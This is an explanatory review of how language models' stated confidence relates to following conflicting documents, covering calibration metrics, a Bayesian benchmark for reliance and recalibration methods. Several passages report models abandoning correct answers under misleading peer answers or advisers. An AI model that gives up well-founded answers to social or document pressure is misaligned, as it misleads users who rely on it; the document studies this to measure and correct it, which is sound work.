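# Stated confidence and context-following in language models, and the effect of recalibrating certainty scores

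## Stated confidence, context-following and how each is measured

A large language model can answer a factual question from memory, meaning what training left in its weights, or from context, meaning text that a user or another program places before the question. When the two disagree, the model must follow one or decline to choose. A model can also state how sure it is of an answer. It seems plausible, but needs checking, that a model keeps its answer when it is very sure and follows a conflicting document when it is unsure.

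*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), an experiment on five models, includes the question of who directed the film *Supercock*. Suppose a model correctly answers Gus Trikonis and puts its confidence at 90%. Gus Trikonis is the *memory answer*, the one the model gives with no document present, and the 90% is its *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalised confidence. The model then reads a one-sentence document that names David Nutter as the director, and gets the question again. This is a *conflicting document*, a supplied text that supports an answer other than the memory answer. If the model now answers David Nutter, that is *context-following*, and the *follow rate* is the share of cases in which it happens.

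A "conflicting" document is one that contradicts the model's memory, which may itself be wrong. Jeripity Venkata's five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so a document that contradicts the model may be right, and following it is neither good nor bad in itself. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) observe in *Task Matters* that earlier work mostly assumed that the model should rely on the context. *ClashEval* (2024) had already examined both whether a model ignores a wrong document and whether it gives up a wrong answer from memory.

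This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches passages and the model answers with them in view. A search tool returns its top-ranked passages even when its index holds no answer, as Selvendran points out in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), so the model gets irrelevant text instead of a signal that the search failed. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, add that accuracy alone is not enough to tell when retrieved text has overridden the model's memory. An engineer who sees high confidence might assume that the model will keep its own answer when given a bad passage. If the model does not, the engineer can add a *gate*, an outside rule that uses a score to choose between the memory answer, the document's answer and abstaining. A gate needs a score that helps identify the right answer, which is a different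 property from predicting what the model will do.

### Three certainties in one exchange

The film case contains three certainties, and papers use the word "confidence" for more than one of them.

| Quantity | In the film case | What one might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before reading | 90% sure of Trikonis | The higher it is, the less the model follows |
| Document certainty | A flat assertion that Nutter directed the film | The higher it is, the more the model follows |
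| Confidence after reading | Perhaps 95% sure of the final answer, whichever it is | No obvious direction |

Confidence before reading is the model's estimate of how likely its answer from memory is to be right. Document certainty is how much certainty the supplied text, or a label attached to it, expresses. Adding the word "possibly" to the sentence about Nutter would lower its document certainty, as would attaching a note that gives the source a 60% chance of being right. An experimenter can set document certainty without changing the fact asserted.

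Confidence after reading is hard to interpret because it refers to whichever answer the model gives after seeing the document. The 95% is confidence in Nutter if the model switched answers, and in Trikonis if it stayed. A move from 90% to 95% is a rise in confidence only if the model stayed, since otherwise the two numbers are about different answers. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) uses this measure, comparing answers and confidence with no context, correct context and misleading context. A separate question is whether confidence still predicts accuracy when the model has been given a document.

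The question "Does confidence track context-following?" can thus refer to several pairs of measures. Comparing confidence before reading with following tests whether the model's own certainty predicts its resistance to the context. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) is an early study of this kind. Comparing document certainty with following tests whether the model gives a hedged text less weight than a confident one. Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?*, call this *context-certainty obedience*, meaning how closely a model's response adjusts to the certainty expressed for the document. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also fits this pair because it examines how a context expresses belief in a claim such as "The capital of France is London". Comparing confidence after reading with following can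 only describe a choice the model has already made, by showing whether it sounds surer when it has switched answers or when it has kept its original one.

Confidence before reading can also be compared with document certainty, and an ideal rule for trusting documents would start from that comparison. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) described the question of when context should override memory as underexplored.

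### Getting a confidence out of a model

The direct way to measure stated confidence is to ask the model for a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A variant asks for a whole number from 0 to 100. With this small change, Llama-3-8B, one of the models they tested, left out the probability label so often that they could keep only 26% of its answers.

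A model's answer and its confidence score can come from separate requests. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried a method they call self-probing, in which one chat session produces the answer and an independent session rates how likely that answer is to be correct. They also had models rate each step of a chain of reasoning and multiplied the ratings, so three steps at 90% each give about 73%.

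A second format is an ordered scale. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5–0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and the model returns only the name of a class. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* uses a coarser scale with four levels. It uses two different prompts to ask each model whether it is certain or uncertain, then combines the replies into levels that run from uncertain both times to certain both times.

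The third format is ordinary language. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) asks for a one-sentence answer that hedges wherever the model is unsure. Several other models, told to ignore what they know about the subject, then score the answer's wording from 0 to 100. Phrases have to be converted to numbers somehow to be used as data, but the conversion is imprecise. Studies cited by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that people use and understand the word "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

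The scores may barely vary, whatever the format. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If nearly every answer has the same score, the score cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones or to predict which documents a model will follow.

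*Token-probability confidence* measures how likely a model was to produce its answer, without asking the model how confident it is. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An experimenter with access to those probabilities can calculate the confidence from them. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

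This score reflects how well words fit together, which is different from belief in a claim. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word fits its neighbours well but the sentence is false. Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. For the same answers, Kim and Kang's average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Giving a model a document changes that preceding text, so part of any difference between its token scores before and after reading may come from the new prompt rather than from new evidence about the film. Some commercial services also return text without probabilities, which leaves stated confidence as the only option.

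### Scoring the choice

After the model reads the document and answers again, Jeripity Venkata codes the reply as +1 if it gives the document's answer, 0 if it keeps the answer from memory and −1 if it does neither. A program assigns the codes by looking for matching pieces of text at least six characters long, ignoring capitalization. "Nutter" is just long enough, but a shorter surname on its own may not be matched, a weakness that Jeripity Venkata acknowledges.

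The "neither" replies include refusals and hedges, such as a remark that the sources disagree. They can be the most sensible replies, but a follow rate is hard to interpret without knowing how they were counted. In the version of the experiment where the model first commits to its own answer, DeepSeek V3 gave "neither" replies 25.5% of the time, compared with between 0.7% and 5.9% for the other four models. DeepSeek followed the document in 53% of all cases. Leaving the "neither" replies out of the total raises that to about 72%, and counting them as following raises it to 79%.

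How researchers treat these replies can also change the apparent link between certainty and following. If a model hedges mostly when it is unsure, dropping the hedges removes mostly low-confidence cases, so the remaining sample is no longer a fair test of whether low confidence leads to following. Jeripity Venkata checked for a related problem, using a film's or person's popularity on Wikipedia as a stand-in for how well the model knows the fact. DeepSeek's "neither" replies were spread evenly across popular and obscure items. Even so, the association between popularity and following (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.32 without those replies and 0.17 with them counted as resistance.

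The choice of document matters as much as the coding. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* makes its corrupted documents by replacing the correct answer with "Tom", which is not a believable answer to many questions. Jeripity Venkata draws false answers at random from entities of a suitable type, and one draw made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model may reject such a document mainly because it is absurd, rather than because the model is confident in its own answer.

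The prompt also affects how often a model follows a document. With identical documents, Jeripity Venkata's models nearly always followed them when told to use only the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Earlier turns in the conversation matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 99.1% of documents shown on their own, but 85.1% when its earlier answer came before them in the conversation. Asking for an answer and a confidence, then showing the document in the same conversation, may therefore by itself lower the follow rate. Asking for the answer and confidence in a separate session avoids this problem.

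### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are correct. In the notation of Ulmer and colleagues, a model with answer ŷ and confidence p̂ is calibrated if p(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂, where y is the correct answer. For example, 45% of the answers it gives with 45% confidence should be correct.

The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Kim and Kang sort answers into ten equal-width bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

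ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. All the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 50 are right, that bin's gap is 10 points and the ECE for all 200 answers is 0.15.

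*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first 100 answers above all have 90% confidence, so they are tied and their AUROC is 0.5. Including the second hundred raises it to about 0.60. A model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside ECE, partly because ECE changes with the model's accuracy even when the confidence scores don't.

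Measuring context-following uses the same confidence scores, taken before the model reads a document, but changes the label from "right or wrong" to "followed or resisted". AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen case where the model followed the document had *lower* confidence before reading than one where it resisted. The example below uses two invented models, each given 200 questions with a conflicting document for every question. There are no "neither" replies.

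| Model | Questions | Confidence before reading | Right from memory | Follows the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 90 | 80 |
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 95% | 50 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 85% | 50 | 90 |

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and its confidence scores predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. However, it is as likely to drop an answer given with 90% confidence as one given with 60%, so its scores predict context-following with an AUROC of only 0.5. Model B is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.40, and its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones, but they predict context-following very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a pattern closer to Model B's.

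A gate that used Model B's answer from memory when its stated confidence was 95%, and the document's answer when it was 85%, would mostly reproduce what the model already does, and the memory answers it kept would be right half the time. Correcting the scores would not help, because both of Model B's groups are right 50% of the time. A *post-hoc mapping*, a function fitted after training that replaces raw scores with corrected ones, would therefore change both 95% and 85% to 50%. The ECE would fall to zero, but the corrected score would no longer predict whether the model follows the document.

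## How confidence should govern reliance on a document, and what remapping a score can change

Whether a model should keep its answer from memory depends on how likely that answer is to be right and how likely the document is to be right. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these two probabilities into a benchmark for judging how often models follow documents. It also shows where a corrected confidence score could help.

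### When a model should follow

Suppose a question has K possible answers. The answer the model recalls from memory has probability p of being right, and the model divides the remaining probability evenly among the other answers, giving each (1 − p)/(K − 1). The document is right with probability r. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the K − 1 wrong answers.

Now suppose the model answers Gus Trikonis and the document names David Nutter. If Nutter is right, that answer started with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1), and the document had probability r of naming it. If Trikonis is right, that answer started with probability p, and the document had probability (1 − r)/(K − 1) of making this particular mistake. Multiplying each pair and dividing the first product by the second makes K − 1 cancel:

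odds for the document's answer over the memory answer = (1 − p)r / (p(1 − r))

These odds exceed 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should follow the document whenever the document is more reliable than the model's own answer. If the model's own answer is at least as likely to be correct as a random guess, no third answer is more likely to be correct than both the document's answer and the model's.

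With r = 0.9 and p = 0.7, the odds in the document's favor are 0.27/0.07 = 3.86, and the model should follow the document. With p = 0.95, they are 0.045/0.095 = 0.47, and the model should keep its own answer, even though the document is right nine times out of ten. The decision therefore depends on both r and p. Yang and Yeung (2026) build a test on this rule in *Resist, Update, Reject*. In their test, a source with a stated reliability of 0.75 should change the answer of a model that is 70% sure but not of one that is 80% sure.

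A model can keep its own answer and still take a document into account. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) calculate that a hint on a four-option question should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by 3r/(1 − r), where r is the probability that the hint is right. A hint no more accurate than a random guess (r = 25%) gives a factor of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A document that is right 40% of the time doubles the odds of its answer. If the model is 70% sure of another answer, its confidence should fall to 64%, but it should keep that answer.

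Abstaining can also be better than giving either answer. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that if a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. On a four-option question with p = 0.40 and r = 0.45, the document's answer is more likely to be right than the memory answer, but its chance is still only 38%.

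Pham Van and Tran use this scoring to argue against any rule that decides in advance which source to follow. Always following the document scores 0.8 per question if 90% of documents are right and −0.8 if 10% are. The score of any fixed rule is a straight line when plotted against the share of documents that are right. The best achievable score is a curve on or above all those lines, and reaching it at every point requires knowing that share.

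### What the benchmark assumes

In the formula, r is the document's accuracy over all questions, including those on which it agrees with the model. An engineer who checks only the conflicts will measure the document's accuracy in conflicts, which is a different quantity. On a two-option question with p = 0.7 and r = 0.9, the document is right in 79% of conflicts. Entering 0.79 as r counts the model's confidence twice, which lowers the odds that the document is right from 3.86 to 1.65.

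The formula also assumes that the document's errors are independent of the model's. If the model learned a false claim from the same website that the document copies, their agreement is weak evidence. Documents can also share errors with each other. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and three documents, each right 65% of the time, contradict it. If the documents' errors are independent, the odds in favor of their answer are 1.60, so the model should adopt it. If all three are copies of one page, they count as a single document and the odds are only 0.46, so the model should keep its own answer.

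Some cases fall in between, such as three news reports that each slightly garble the same press release. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for reports of this accuracy. When the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, three that agree are worth 1.7 independent ones. That brings the odds in the example to 0.72, so the model should still resist.

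The benchmark doesn't always call for a link between confidence and following. If nearly every document is right, r is above almost every p, and the model should follow the document whether its confidence is 60% or 95%. A flat relation is a fault only if r is above p in some cases and below it in others, and the task lets the model decide whether to follow the document. The first condition requires documents to vary in reliability, or at least to be wrong often enough. An instruction such as "answer using only this document" rules out the second.

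When the models in Jeripity Venkata's study saw a document without first committing to an answer, four of the five followed it in 97–100% of cases about obscure subjects and 94–99% of cases about famous ones. These rates are nearly the same, but the prompt gave no hint that the document might be unreliable. A model that assumed r = 0.99 would behave in much the same way and would satisfy the benchmark given that assumption. To show that a model misuses its confidence, an experimenter therefore has to state r or otherwise make it clear.

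### Three ways to remap a score

The benchmark requires a p that matches how often the model is right. If a model's answers are right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, p should be 0.70, and a post-hoc mapping makes that correction. The three standard mappings are all fitted to questions with known answers, set aside for this purpose. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) used 200 such questions per task to correct the stated confidence of eleven models.

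Two of the mappings work on log-odds. The logit function turns a confidence c into log-odds, logit(c) = log(c/(1 − c)), and the sigmoid function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single positive number T:

ĉ = σ(logit(c)/T)

A T above 1 pulls scores toward 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. With T = 3.5, a stated 95% becomes 70%, 80% becomes 60%, and 50% does not change. Shen searched for the T between 0.1 and 100 that gave the lowest ECE. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, instead minimised the negative log-likelihood, which sums −log ĉ over right answers and −log(1 − ĉ) over wrong ones, so confident mistakes add the most to the total.

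*Platt scaling* adds a second parameter, which shifts all the log-odds up or down:

ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

Fitting a and b is an ordinary logistic regression of "right or wrong" on the logit of the stated score. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.625, a stated 95% again becomes 70%, but a stated 60% becomes 40%. (A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so in practice one first lowers it slightly.)

The shift matters because temperature scaling can never move a score from above 50% to below it. Shen proves that if every stated score is above 50% and the model's accuracy is below 50%, the ECE stays greater than 0.5 minus the accuracy at any T. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, got 22.4% of questions right on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276. Temperature scaling reached 0.283, while Platt scaling reached 0.060.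 This limit applied to eight of the 22 combinations of model and task.

*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing function g that minimises Σ(g(cᵢ) − yᵢ)², without assuming a formula for g. Here cᵢ is the stated confidence in an answer, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm starts from the accuracy at each stated level and merges neighbouring levels that are out of order. Suppose answers stated at 70%, 80% and 90% are right 50%, 65% and 55% of the time, with equally many answers at each level. The last two are out of order, so the algorithm averages them, and the corrected scores are 50%, 60% and 60%.

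### Why the ranking stays put

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive, so both preserve the order of the scores. AUROC depends only on that order, so it cannot change. Shen proves this for telling right answers from wrong ones, but the proof doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it also applies to "followed" and "resisted". If a model's stated confidence predicts following with an AUROC of 0.55, the AUROC will still be 0.55 after scaling with any temperature. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* leaves stated scores uncorrected for this reason.

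Other measures of the link between stated confidence and document-following can change when scores are remapped, which can look like an improvement even though the model's behaviour is the same in every case. For example, a model might follow 90% of conflicting documents when it states 80% confidence and 60% when it states 95%, so its follow rate drops by 2 points for each point of confidence. Temperature scaling with T = 3.5 changes the two scores to 60% and 70%, and the drop becomes 3 points per point of confidence.

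The argument covers one mapping, applied to one score, with the model's choices already on record. It has exceptions.

Isotonic regression can create ties by giving the same corrected score to cases that used to have different scores. In Shen's data, the models used an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels per task. Isotonic regression reduced that average to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one level. Merging levels can lower the AUROC for following, or raise it if the merged levels were in the wrong order. The invented Model B in the previous section, whose two scores both became 50%, is an extreme case of merging. Platt scaling also ties every case if the fitted slope a is zero, and reverses the ranking if a is negative, but in Shen's data a was always positive.

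Recalibration can also change how cases rank against each other when they come from several domains and each domain has its own mapping. Shen found that Qwen2.5-7B needed T = 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and T = 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Correction would therefore move an ARC answer stated at 85% to 86% and a TruthfulQA answer stated at 95% to 58%, which reverses their order. AUROC within each set is unchanged, but AUROC for the two sets together may go up or down.

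A mapping can also use information besides the score. The version of temperature scaling that applies to token probabilities divides the raw scores of all the options by T and renormalises, so the new top probability depends on how the remaining probability was divided as well as on the old top probability. Hao and colleagues write that their calibration methods do not alter the ranking of samples, but with three or more options this version can. Suppose the options on one question have probabilities of 62%, 19% and 19%, and those on another have 60%, 39% and 1%. With T = 2, the leading options move to 47% and 52%, so the second question now ranks higher.

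More often the extra input is deliberate. Pham Van and Tran train a classifier that scores each candidate answer using its source, whether the sources agree, and notes the model first writes about what it knows. Such a score can rank cases better than stated confidence does, but only if the added information helps show which source is right. The size of the disagreement between the model and the document doesn't help with this. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives a document more influence the further it moves the model's next-token probabilities. When Pham Van and Tran ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with wrong documents, its average weight was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so the weight reflected the conflict but didn't indicate which answer to prefer.

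### Where a correction can act

A corrected score has an effect only if someone uses it in what the user sees, in a gate, in the certainty label that the model reads, or in training. Only the last two uses can change whether the model itself follows a document.

Correcting the confidence shown to a user, whether as a number or in words, may change how far the user trusts the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* samples 20 responses to a question, groups them by meaning and chooses one from the largest group as the answer. It then looks up hedging phrases that fit a calibrated confidence estimate, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. The correction therefore doesn't affect which answer is chosen.

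Remapping a confidence score can change which answer a gate returns. Suppose a model's stated confidence in its memory answer is 95%, and the search tool's documents are right 80% of the time. With the raw score, the odds for the document's answer are (0.05 × 0.80)/(0.95 × 0.20) = 0.21, so the gate keeps the memory answer. If a mapping corrects 0.95 to 0.70 without changing how cases rank by confidence, the odds become (0.30 × 0.80)/(0.70 × 0.20) = 1.71, and the gate returns the document's answer.

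The mapping moved the cut-off. With T = 3.5, a corrected score of 80% corresponds to a stated 99.2%, so the rule "use the document unless the model's stated confidence is above 99.2%" would give the same decisions without any mapping. With calibration, the engineer doesn't have to find that number by trial and error.

Remapping has more effect when documents differ in reliability, because no single confidence cut-off then applies to all of them. Suppose a memory answer stated at 95% conflicts with a document of reliability r = 0.90, and one stated at 80% conflicts with a document of r = 0.70. With raw scores, the odds for the documents are 0.47 and 0.58, so the second document has the higher odds. With corrected scores, they are 3.9 and 1.6, so the first document does. The order of cases by the gate's odds can change even though their order by confidence does not, because the odds also depend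 on r.

The estimate for the document's answer may need correcting as well. Pham Van and Tran train their classifier on data in which a quarter of the documents are correct, and let the user enter a different share, π. The gate then adds logit(π) − logit(0.25) to the log-odds of every answer taken from a document. Raising π to 0.75 multiplies the odds by nine, so an answer scored at 40% rises to 86%. The correction is exact only if the new setting differs from the training data solely in the share of correct documents, which is often not the case.

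Calibration also makes scores comparable between models. Hao and colleagues use this in a gate that sends a question to a larger model when the expected gain in confidence is big enough. Shen's gate either answers a question or passes it to a person. It sets a cut-off, counts the errors among calibration answers that score above it, and computes an upper limit on the true error rate (the Clopper–Pearson bound) that holds with 95% confidence. For a cut-off fixed in advance, 29 answers without an error certify an error rate below 10%. Choosing the best of 20 cut-offs raises the number needed to 57, because one of them may look good by luck. The bound assumes that future questions resemble those in the calibration set.

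A calibrated score may be of little use if it ranks right and wrong answers poorly. Shen could certify three of the 22 model-task combinations at a permitted error rate of 20%, and none at 10%. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly and had a corrected ECE of 0.05, but it could not be certified even at 20%. Its AUROC for spotting its own errors was 0.509, so raising the cut-off removed right answers about as often as wrong ones.

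Changing the certainty label that the model reads gives it a new input, which may change its choices, so the ranking argument no longer applies. For example, if a source labelled "95% reliable" turns out to be right 70% of the time, an engineer can replace the label before the model reads it. Shayegh and colleagues propose this kind of certainty recalibration as one of three parts of a strategy for improving context-certainty obedience. The other two are reminding the model of its earlier answer and simplifying the text.

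The best label may not be the calibrated one. Pham Van and Tran add hedges to the notes on the model's own knowledge before passing them to a second call. They weight each hedge by how much the note matters. A note with a 50% chance of being true gets the hedge for a 67% chance if it would help answer the question, and the hedge for a 20% chance if it is peripheral. These hedges are meant to steer the answer, and someone who reads them as probabilities of truth will be misled.

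The fourth place is the model's weights. Yang and Yeung used preference optimisation to train Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer the one that followed the rule "switch only if r exceeds p". The model's accuracy in choosing between switching and keeping rose from 64% to 84%, and it required a more reliable source before switching when its own evidence was stronger, though its threshold was about 0.1 too high. Training it to imitate the correct replies left accuracy at 50%. The labels also have to depend on the source's reliability. When they did not, stronger training to accept reliable sources raised acceptance from 0% to 97%, but rejection of a source no better than a coin flip fell from 85% to 0%.

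### Right answers or actual choices

The mappings so far have been fitted to correctness, so a corrected 70% means "right 70% of the time". One can also fit a mapping to behaviour, so that its output is the chance that the model will follow the document. The two mappings can give very different numbers for the same raw score.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, fitted both. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model of stated accuracy had picked the other one. They first corrected its token-probability confidence by temperature scaling on the right answers, which gave T = 3.3. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to how often the model switched at each level of corrected confidence. In the condition that hid the model's first answer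 from it, the curve crossed 50% at these points:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When the adviser was 60% accurate, the model had an even chance of dropping an answer that was about 92% likely to be right. It acted as if its confidence in that answer were 0.60. The choices alone can't show whether it treated its own answer as less reliable than its score implied or the adviser as more reliable than it was, because the benchmark depends only on the difference in log-odds between the model's confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

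Whether to fit the mapping to correctness or to behaviour depends on its use. A gate needs one fitted to correctness, because one fitted to behaviour would make it drop the 92% answer about half the time, as the model already does. Forecasting which bad documents will mislead the model requires a mapping fitted to behaviour. Stated confidence may be better suited to this forecast than to judging correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, confidence on a ten-class scale predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. But a forecast based on confidence alone will not carry over from one source to another. At a confidence of 0.85, Gemma usually kept its answer against the 50% adviser and usually gave it up to the 60% one.

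## Studies that compare stated confidence with the choice to follow or resist a document

The Gemma experiment recorded the model's confidence before the adviser's answer appeared. Some studies of documents also measure confidence first, so they can test whether it predicts the model's choice to follow or resist the document. Others measure it after the document appears, so the rating may result from the choice.

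### Ratings taken before the document

*When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* tested the forecast in 2024 on LLaMA2-Chat-7B, GPT-3.5 Instruct and ChatGPT, which are now several generations old. The four certainty levels described earlier combine each model's replies to two prompts. One prompt was plain, and the other asked for an explanation and warned the model that it would be punished for calling a wrong answer certain.

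The researchers then supplied a document for each of 1,691 questions and told each model to decide whether to use it. In one run the document contained the right answer (a "gold" document), and in the other "Tom" replaced the right answer. All three models relied on the document less as their certainty rose, though their reliance was fairly high overall.

The gold documents are weak evidence for this. The researchers counted a model as relying on a document if its new answer overlapped more with the text than its old answer did. If the old answer was right, it already matched the document, so the overlap had little room to rise. Answers given with more certainty were also right more often. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, ChatGPT was right on 46% of the questions where it called itself certain and 19% of those where it called itself uncertain. Measured reliance would therefore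 fall as certainty rose, even if the model used every document in the same way. For the "Tom" documents, the researchers instead counted right answers that turned wrong, which avoids this problem.

The certainty reports also shifted with wording. LLaMA2 reported uncertainty on 17% of Natural Questions items with the plain prompt, 69% with the threat of punishment, and 97% when a follow-up message challenged its answer. The challenge reduced overconfidence only because the model then reported uncertainty on nearly every item, including 97% of those it had answered correctly. Asking for an explanation worked better on GPT-4. In a sample of 500 questions, the share of answers that were wrong but reported as certain fell from 30% to 21%, and accuracy rose from 59% to 67%. Adding the threat lowered that share to 17%, with accuracy at 65%.

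The researchers used these reports to decide when to fetch a document, doing so only when the model said it was uncertain. With the combined prompt, ChatGPT scored 55.6% on Natural Questions while fetching documents for 23% of the questions, compared with 50.6% when it always got one. Most of that gain came from the prompt, since ChatGPT scored 53.6% with the same prompt and no documents. When every document was a gold document, always fetching scored 80.0% and selective fetching scored 64.6%, because selective fetching provided no document when the model was certain of a wrong answer.

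*ClashEval*, also from 2024, measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model how certain it was. Its 1,294 questions cover six domains, including drug dosages, Olympic records and recent news. The researchers altered the answer in each document by varying amounts. They multiplied dosages by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or comically (Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, respectively).

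For the three models that exposed token probabilities, the researchers sorted questions into ten bins by the probability of the memory answer and fitted a line to the follow rates. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. Raising the probability of the memory answer from 50% to 90% lowers the follow rate by 4 points at the shallowest slope and by 18 points at the steepest.

A line through ten averages can hide much of the variation among individual cases. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the follow rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 35%, the steepest slope in the study, the AUROC for predicting a single choice would be about 0.65. That is better than guessing, but predictions about particular documents would often be wrong.

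Other things affected the choice in *ClashEval* too. Models rejected altered values more often the further they were from the truth. When GPT-4 had instructions to use its own judgment rather than adhere strictly to the text, it followed less overall and its follow rate fell more steeply with confidence. The choice of model also made a large difference. When only the memory answer was right, GPT-4o took the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%, although both took it 90% of the time when only the document was right. (The researchers also corrected the probabilities by percentile to choose between the two answers, which is a remapping experiment.)

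### A small gap in a debate, and a large one

The largest test of confidence stated as a number comes from debates between copies of a model. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o separately answer 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again after seeing only the other four copies' answers. This list of answers works like a very short document that may contradict the model.

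The researchers also asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other answers, and 37% of the answers changed. They therefore counted a copy as conforming only if it kept its answer in this control and switched to another copy's answer after seeing the list. Copies that conformed had stated an average confidence of 96.7 beforehand, compared with 97.4 for those that kept their answer throughout. This difference, about 0.12 standard deviations, is far too small to tell which group an individual copy belongs to. Token probabilities separated the groups little better, at 85.8% for copies that conformed and 88.6% for those that did not change their answer.

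The makeup of the group predicted switches to a wrong answer much better than confidence did. Among copies that started with the right answer and kept it in the control, 68% switched to a wrong one when none of the other four agreed with them, compared with 6% when three agreed. A statistical model that used only features of the group's makeup predicted these harmful switches with an AUROC of 0.79. One that used confidence and other features unrelated to the group scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

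A second experiment in the same paper had very different results. Hao, Wu and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had each answered correctly, then showed both models three anonymous peers supporting the same wrong answer and one supporting the right answer. GPT-4o gave up its answer in 5% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 3%. The models had been less confident in the answers they gave up than in those they kept, by 1.3 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Qwen3-Plus.

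The two results are probably compatible. The main experiment kept only questions on which copies of the same model disagreed, which removed most of the easy ones and narrowed the range of confidence. The pressure also varied from case to case, which could hide a weak signal. The second experiment included easy questions and held the pressure constant. Confidence may therefore distinguish secure answers from shaky ones but be of little use for ranking the shaky ones, where a forecast would be most useful.

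In the control without peers, copies that changed their answers with no outside prompting had the lowest stated confidence of all, at 96.4, so low confidence goes with unstable answers in general. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* counted any right answer that turned wrong as reliance on the corrupted document, so some of its trend may be instability that would have appeared without a document.

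### Consistent answers can still give way

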